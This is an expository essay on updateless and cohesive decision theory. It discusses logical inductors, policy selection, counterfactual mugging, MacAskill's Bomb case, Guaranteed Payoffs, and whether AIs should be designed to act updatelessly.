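In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a more general way to assign such probabilities, called logical induction. A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the probability assigned to the sentence. A separate process proves more and more theorems over time. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices and theorems. The market sets its prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited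 amount.

If no fast trader can predict a particular digit of pi, the share for "this digit is even" should cost about 50 cents. Once the market has had time to compute the digit, the price moves close to $0 or $1. The inductor therefore assigns sensible probabilities to claims about a digit both before and after computing it.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski describes an agent who runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early prices to choose a policy. She then runs it for much longer, and the policy determines how she acts on the later prices. In counterfactual mugging, she chooses a policy of paying as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute, even though she may know the digit by the time Omega asks for the money.

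The method also helps when the predictor is less powerful than the agent. Suppose the agent has enough computing time to simulate the predictor and see whether it has filled box B. If she chooses after running the simulation, she is in much the same position as an agent with transparent boxes, and she takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves box B empty. If she instead chooses her policy using the beliefs she held before she could run the simulation, one-boxing looks better. The predictor can work out that she will one-box, so it fills box B. Early mathematical beliefs may therefore be useful to an agent even if nobody ever offers her a bet on pi.

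In evidential cohesive theory, the agent doesn't need early beliefs here. The result of the predictor's calculation depends on what sort of agent she is, which is a contingent fact, so even a logically omniscient ur-prior leaves the result open.

Demski's agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. But Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because he has no principled way to decide how early the early market should be.

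### Too early or too late

Suppose the early market can compute the first 5,000 digits of pi but no more. An agent who uses it pays Omega on the 10,000th digit and refuses on any even digit among the first 5,000. If she wants to pay on those earlier digits too, she has to stop the market sooner. But a market that hasn't had time to compute the 1,000th digit may not have learned much else. Its prices might not yet reflect that Omega's prediction depends on her policy, in which case she sees no reason to pay. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent who wants to pay on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

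If the market is stopped too late, it will already have computed the digit, so even an agent who ignores her observations has in effect updated on the mathematics.

Richard Ngo asks in a comment why the agent couldn't use an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. She could then calculate the stopping point, but somebody would still have to choose the even earlier market. A reply suggests relying on human intuitions about what to ignore. An AI that ignores too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

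The right stopping point can also depend on how one describes the problem. In another of Demski's cases, a designer builds an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that chooses its policy before knowing whether it exists will decide to plant flowers. But the designer might build facts about the agent, or its sensory data, into the market from the start. The agent could then infer at every stage of the market that it exists, and would have no reason to plant anything.

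In one case, Troll Bridge, no stopping point seems to work. Demski's agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn what happens. A troll blows up the bridge if she crosses as one of these experiments, but otherwise lets her cross safely. She ought to cross on ordinary occasions, but Demski sketches a proof, using Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that leads her to believe crossing is bad. Stopping the early market sooner only delays this, because the early market gets more computing time as she faces later problems in the series with more time herself, and it eventually finds the proof. Demski hadn't checked the details but was fairly sure of the conclusion.

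He doesn't think there is a correct stage to discover. At each stage, the agent can ask what else would probably be true if she chose a certain policy, and the answers change as the market learns more. Some stages give answers close to our intuitions, but he sees nothing else that distinguishes them. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes measuring logical dependence by how much information two heuristic arguments share. This would work even for an agent who already knows all the facts, so she wouldn't need to recreate an earlier state of ignorance to find out what depends on what. We still need to check whether the resulting connections match our intuitions.

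### Whether Omega can lie about pi

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether we should want to ignore logical evidence. It considers an inductor advanced enough to predict a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2 provided her policy is to pay when asked. If the digit is 0, Omega asks her for $1. Suppose she is 99% sure that the digit is 1. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97. If she is 99% sure that it is 0, the same policy is worth −$0.97, so she refuses. She nearly always gets the reward when one is available and keeps her dollar when it isn't, like the omniscient cohesive agent who knows when someone has told her a false digit.

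Nesov would answer that Omega can alter her calculation. But a logical inductor contains traders that compute pi in very many ways. Some use familiar algorithms, some use algorithms nobody has invented yet, and some work on encrypted numbers or check their own results for tampering. To make all of them return the wrong digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

Suppose Omega instead alters only the calculations it recognises. Take two inductors that would both win the bet, since the digit is 1. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods Omega doesn't recognise. A therefore still believes the digit is 1 when Omega tries to make it believe 0, and under its policy it pays. In inductor B, most of the money belongs to traders that Omega can alter, so B believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega rewards A but not B, although they differ only in how they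 calculate. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this an unfair problem, because Omega rewards a way of thinking rather than a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem on the grounds that its predictor responds only to what people choose, so they could hardly use the same defence here.

Even an agent who wants to satisfy Omega shouldn't ignore all evidence. Suppose a bet depends on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and she can first look at an auxiliary bit that matches it 75% of the time. She wins $2 when the bit is 1 if she would pay $1 when it is 0. If she always pays, she can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If she looks first and pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1, she can expect 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

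Looking first helps only if Omega holds the auxiliary bit fixed when imagining a different main bit. If Omega might change both, the agent should choose her policy before looking. In general, she should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed and ignore only what it will vary. How much she should ignore therefore depends on the predictor, so she can't settle this in advance if she doesn't know which predictor she will meet.

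### Agents who cannot plan for everything

Choosing a complete policy in advance also takes more computation than any real agent has. In a 2024 series of LessWrong posts, Diffractor tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) separates observations for which an agent has planned her response from those for which she couldn't or didn't. If she has never thought about the 10,000th digit of pi before Omega mentions it, hearing the digit would presumably be an unplanned observation.

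According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent evaluates an act by adding up several kinds of effect, including ordinary effects on the future, "retrocausal" effects on the past (which would cover a prediction she has already influenced), and "acausal" effects on other branches, such as the one where Omega pays. The formula also contains a correction, which Diffractor hadn't expected, for cases where an early commitment can have an influence that a later decision lacks and the earlier self may foresee that her later self will overlook this. Diffractor assumes that these cases are rare and that the agent has a limited budget for acts she can justify only by such effects.

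*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the argument about successors. It studies when an agent would preserve her own properties over time, a feature known as tiling. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for earlier work on agents who must prove that their actions meet some standard. Agents who reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle, and Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Such results would show when an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite herself, but not whether she ought to pay once she has computed the digit.

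### DiGiovanni's missing earlier self

The argument about successors assumes that somebody once stood to gain from a commitment. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni accepts that it may be reasonable for an agent to convince herself of updatelessness if she expects to benefit from it. But he thinks people use this justification in cases where it doesn't apply, including logical updatelessness. Nobody "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist", so nobody could have made a commitment from there.

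This objection is strong for the flower-planting agent, which would have to choose a policy as if it didn't know that it existed. It is weaker for the 10,000th digit of pi, because almost everyone who knows that digit once didn't, and could have considered Omega's deal at the time. The case of 2 + 2 = 4 falls in between. An agent may not have known this as a young child, but a child who can't add two and two can't compare $4,950 with nothing either. So if the argument for ignoring logical evidence depends on a real earlier self who could have considered the deal, it covers hard facts the agent learned late but not the simple ones needed to think about the deal.

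A defender could answer that the earlier standpoint was always hypothetical, as it is in Meacham's theory. The defender would then have to give up the argument from successors, which is about what an actual AI would write, and find another reason to care about worlds where pi has different digits.

### A cohesive theory without omniscience

Meacham's formula doesn't rule out a version of cohesive theory whose ur-prior gives some theorems a credence below one. He requires a probability function over a space of possibilities but doesn't say which possibilities the space contains. We could add worlds where sentences combine correctly under "and", "or" and "not" but the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. The ur-prior could then give each parity a credence of one half, and the agent would pay. Her strategy could also assign an act to the decision problem in which she is certain that the 10,001st digit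 is even, so Omega would have something to predict.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a similar construction, which assigns utilities to worlds of this kind and chooses policies without assuming that any particular mathematical theory is true. The construction fails because an agent can be undecided about which theory is true without being undecided about the results of computations. She may start with no theorems and still compute the digit while forming her beliefs. A cohesive theorist would have to specify the ur-prior's credence in each parity directly or limit how much calculation goes into it.

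The revised theory would also lose some simplicity. An agent with no evidence about the world still has to know some mathematics, but its lack of evidence doesn't determine how much. Objective Bayesians would need to find a single correct degree of ignorance about pi. The agent would need utilities for impossible worlds, and the causal version would need a rule for which impossible world is nearest to another. If the theorist used a logical inductor's prices instead, those prices might not fully obey the laws of probability at any given stage. The argument that cohesive and updating agents agree in ordinary cases, which adds up one term for each thing the agent might learn, would then no longer be guaranteed to work.

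Meacham has a reason to keep omniscience. He says in a footnote that decision theory is about which acts an agent ought to perform, not how she ought to reason. On that view, an agent ought to refuse Omega's deal on the 10,000th digit even if she has no way of finding out what the digit is, much as she ought to choose the right answer in a quiz. She can fail to meet this standard without having reasoned badly. UDT is meant for an algorithm that has to compute its own output, so it can't ignore how much computation a calculation takes.

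## Whether an earlier standpoint should govern a later act

The main objection to both theories is that someone who pays Omega has no reason to do so. She knows that the coin has landed on the losing side, so she gives up $100 for the sake of a possibility she has ruled out. Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would keep it quiet. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

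Several people had put a similar complaint to Meacham, asking why an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replies that it depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility in the orthodox way, the critics are assuming the theory he is questioning. If it means doing what cohesive theory prescribes, a cohesive agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. If the critics are instead asking why anyone should believe cohesive theory, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that its advice about cases seems right, and he thinks it is arguably more appealing than orthodox theory in several ways.

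The first half of this reply shows that the critics haven't proved their point, but gives them no reason to change their minds. They could equally say that Meacham assumes his own theory when he lets initial credences rank the strategies. The second half rests the theory on our intuitions about cases, so a case where the theory's advice seems terrible counts directly against it.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill supplied such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She made a mistake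 only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. You find a note from her explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

Both updating theories recommend paying the $100. MacAskill aims the case at functional theory, which recommends taking Left. The other theories' recommendations follow from their definitions. Suppose dying is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. If your policy is to take Right on seeing the bomb, you lose $100 almost every time. If your policy is to take Left, you lose nothing unless the predictor errs, so your expected loss is *D*/10²⁴ dollars. Unless *D* is more than 10²⁶, taking Left is therefore the better policy, and evidential cohesive theory and UDT recommend it even when you can see that you will burn to death.

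Causal cohesive theory recommends taking Right if imaging holds the prediction fixed. Your strategy then doesn't affect whether the bomb is in Left, and if your strategy is to take Right when you see the bomb, you lose $100 instead of dying. The theory recommends Left only if we imagine you committing yourself before the predictor ran her simulation.

The predictor's extreme accuracy matters a great deal. If she were right 99% of the time, Left would be the better policy only for someone who valued their own life at less than $9,900.

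In a comment alongside Demski's, Dai points out that UDT's advice also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left, it took Left, as anyone would. In that case, you see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, and your response to it doesn't affect her prediction, so UDT tells you to take Right. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb, which the rest of this discussion assumes.

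Another commenter thinks it more likely that you are misinformed about the predictor. Even a small doubt of this kind would change the advice. Suppose you value your life at $10 million, and your prior puts the chance that the bomb would be in Left whatever you were going to do at more than 1 in 100,000. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of more than $100, so evidential cohesive theory and UDT tell you to take Right. Few people could be sure enough of the story to rule out such a doubt, which may be part of why taking Left seems mad. But MacAskill can stipulate that you are sure, and many people will still find the advice to take Left absurd.

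### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill also argues from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. The principle isn't stated in terms of expected utility, so a critic can use it without assuming the whole of orthodox theory. MacAskill thinks we could state a similar principle for people who are nearly certain, in case someone objects that nobody should be completely certain of anything.

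However, Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because once the hitchhiker is in town, she knows that she will be $1,000 richer if she doesn't pay. It also forbids taking only one box when the agent can see that both are full, because she knows that she will be $1,000 richer if she takes both. So anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay must reject Guaranteed Payoffs, and needs some other reason for taking Right in Bomb.

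Demski rejects the principle because he judges agents by how they do on average when put into a problem. He adds that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it. In Bomb, people who would take Left do better than people who would take Right, with odds of a trillion trillion to one. He compares objecting that someone who takes Left burns to objecting to a good bet because the gambler lost.

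The comparison is incomplete because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. She is more like a gambler who can leave the casino without paying her losses. A casino that foresaw this would not have let her play, but in Bomb the predictor is dead and she faces no more bets.

Demski answers a smaller objection more convincingly. MacAskill imagines that you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks a theory that maximises expected utility by your prior would have you eat avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, even by your prior, is to eat whichever you turn out to like, just as the best policy for the umbrella was to follow the forecast. The dispute is about cases where the policy that looks best beforehand makes someone worse off when she follows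 it.

### Who gets the benefit

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* divides such cases by who gains. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in her actual situation by choosing from an earlier standpoint. His example is an agent who could simulate a weaker predictor but chooses her policy first, and so gets the million herself. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves whom she no longer believes in. Whether there is any gain then depends entirely on her prior, so a bad prior can make her pay for nothing.

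Demski doesn't classify the other cases, but we can extend his distinction by asking whether the person who makes the sacrifice also has the benefit:

| Case | What she gives up | Who has the benefit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | She does, if the predictor was right | All-upside |
| Transparent boxes, both full | $1,000 | She does | All-upside |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | She does | All-upside |
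| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | She would have, if the coin had landed the other way | Mixed-upside |
| Bomb | Her life | She would have, if the predictor had been right | Mixed-upside |

In the opaque Newcomb problem, the agent hasn't ruled out anything about what is in box B, so the main objection doesn't arise. It arises in the next two cases because the agent already has the million or has been rescued, and keeping her $1,000 can't change that. But she is probably in that position only because she is someone who would give up the $1,000, and she is still far better off after giving it up.

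In Bomb, people whose policy is to take Left see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake about them. They die because of a policy that would have saved them $100 if she had predicted correctly. If she never made mistakes, nobody with this policy would see a bomb, and the policy would have no downside. In Meacham's version of the transparent boxes, the agent who sees an empty box and leaves the $1,000 anyway is in the same position as the person who burns in Bomb, though she loses much less.

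This suggests a middle position, in which the agent pays the driver but refuses Omega and takes Right. Neither cohesive theory nor UDT can support it on these grounds, since both add up the value of a policy over all possibilities regardless of who gains. Demski says it is quite possible to build a theory that handles only the all-upside cases, and he finds it plausible that the two types of case need different mechanisms.

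A commenter objects that such a theory wouldn't last, because a follower who expected to meet Omega tomorrow would turn herself into someone who pays. Demski replies that logical uncertainty may force us to give up this kind of consistency anyway. The objection also shows only that she should change herself before the toss, when, as far as she knows, the coin could still land in her favor.

### Values centred on oneself

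Dai attributes the problem in Bomb to UDT's utility function, which can't represent selfish values. If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. In the thread with Demski, Dai describes how a selfish person would reason. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. So she should take Right.

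UDT can't represent this reasoning, because it makes an agent care about her copies as she cares about herself. Dai thinks this could be a problem for a theory meant for humans, but not for designing an AI, because he sees no sense in giving an AI such values.

Someone replies that even a selfish person, before she opened her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agrees, but the selfish person could answer that she never bound herself and that, given her values, taking Right is rational. He isn't sure how to respond unless someone can show that her values are wrong.

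Meacham's theory may have more room for selfish values. He assigns utilities to the elements of a "space of possibilities" and doesn't say whether a possibility includes facts about who the agent is and what time it is. Greene seems to assume that it does, since he describes an agent with no evidence wondering whether she is before or after the prediction. If a possibility does include such facts, a cohesive agent can care about herself in particular.

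This doesn't by itself give her a reason to take Right. Let *h* be her initial credence that she is the real person, and suppose that she cares only about what happens to herself, whoever she turns out to be. Her expected loss is then *h* × *D*/10²⁴ from the policy of taking Left and about *h* × $100 from the policy of taking Right. Since *h* multiplies both amounts, Left is still better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. Dai's selfish person takes Right partly because she is selfish and partly because she takes the bomb in front of her as settled, so self-centred values explain only part of the disagreement.

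Meacham's second formula gives the later standpoint more weight, because it uses the agent's current utilities. Suppose that once the coin has landed, she no longer cares how she would have fared if it had landed the other way. All the worlds where she wins the toss are then equally good to her, so paying Omega has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50 and no benefit, and she refuses. Under the first formula she still pays, because she initially cared how she would fare whichever way the coin landed.

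### Judging theories by their success

Greene thinks we should settle such disputes by imagining an experiment, like a scientist's test of a medicine, and seeing who does well. The result depends on what the experiment varies. If it varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes always end up $1,000 richer than those who take one, whether or not they can see inside. If it varies the decision theory that people follow, and lets the prediction change accordingly, those who take one box tend to get $1 million and those who take both tend to get $1,000.

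He favours varying the theory people follow while giving them all the same goals, abilities, luck and accurate beliefs. The most rational people should then tend to do best. Bad luck or false beliefs can stop a person from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as a further handicap. He excludes experiments in which someone rewards or punishes people for the theory they follow, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

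Greene doesn't discuss Bomb, but his experiment would favour taking Left if people adopt their theories before the predictor examines them. If the predictor made her prediction before they were born, the experiment wouldn't favour either box. Greene says that such an experiment tests whatever produced the agents, not how rationally they decide.

His method gives no clear answer in counterfactual mugging. It holds fixed anything the agent's theory can't influence, which includes the coin. If we hold the coin fixed on the losing side, everyone who pays loses $100 and everyone who refuses loses nothing. If we let it land both ways, those who pay gain $4,950 on average. So the experiment supports paying only if we have already decided to count the tosses that went the other way, and the objector denies that we should.

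MacAskill thinks that people who argue from success confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of which procedure to follow. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb such as not bringing your queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can be correct about which acts are right without being a good procedure to follow. A causal theorist can say that the hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, and still say that paying is the wrong act.

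Schwarz also argues that once someone is blackmailing you, you do better by paying. Refusers are more successful only if we also count the blackmail they avoid. He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should count avoided blackmail, but he would build a causal agent with different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, he should refuse according to causal theory, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that hardly matters because such situations practically never arise.

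### Keeping faith with a past self

A proposal from July 2026 drops the claim that taking Left is rational. Both sides accept that it often helps to bind yourself before a predictor examines you. The proposal is to do this once for all such cases, by committing now to act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act. If you later face the bomb, you take Left out of loyalty to your past self, much as you might get up early because you told yourself to the night before. Decision theorists can still call the act irrational. On this view, Meacham's theory is the closest academic relative of functional theory, but he makes it harder to accept by presenting such acts as rational.

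This makes it easier to imagine a real person taking Left. But like resolute choice, it gives a reason only to people who have made the commitment. A causal agent who commits today also gains nothing from a prediction made yesterday. The author replies that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter.

If the commitment leaves her physically able to take Right, she can still ask why loyalty to her past self is worth dying for. If it doesn't, she has no choice to make, so the proposal is no guide to what she should choose.

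### What is rational and what to build

In his online discussion with Dai, Kollin separates three questions that he thinks people often confuse: whether it is rational to be updateless, whether we should build an updateless AI, and whether some agents will commit to being updateless. He expects the answers to differ.

The main objection applies most directly to the first question. An engineer who writes an agent's code before Omega tosses the coin has an ordinary reason to make it pay, because he doesn't know which way the coin will land. He can do so and still agree with the objector about what someone should do after it has landed. He also may not want to build exactly what UDT describes. MacAskill expects the best design for an AI to be far messier than any of these theories, and to depend on its computing power and the world it will operate in.

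Kollin says he hasn't seen a good argument that paying in counterfactual mugging is rational. Dai isn't sure whether he would pay, and considers the case an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer. He is more certain that we should build AIs that do pay.
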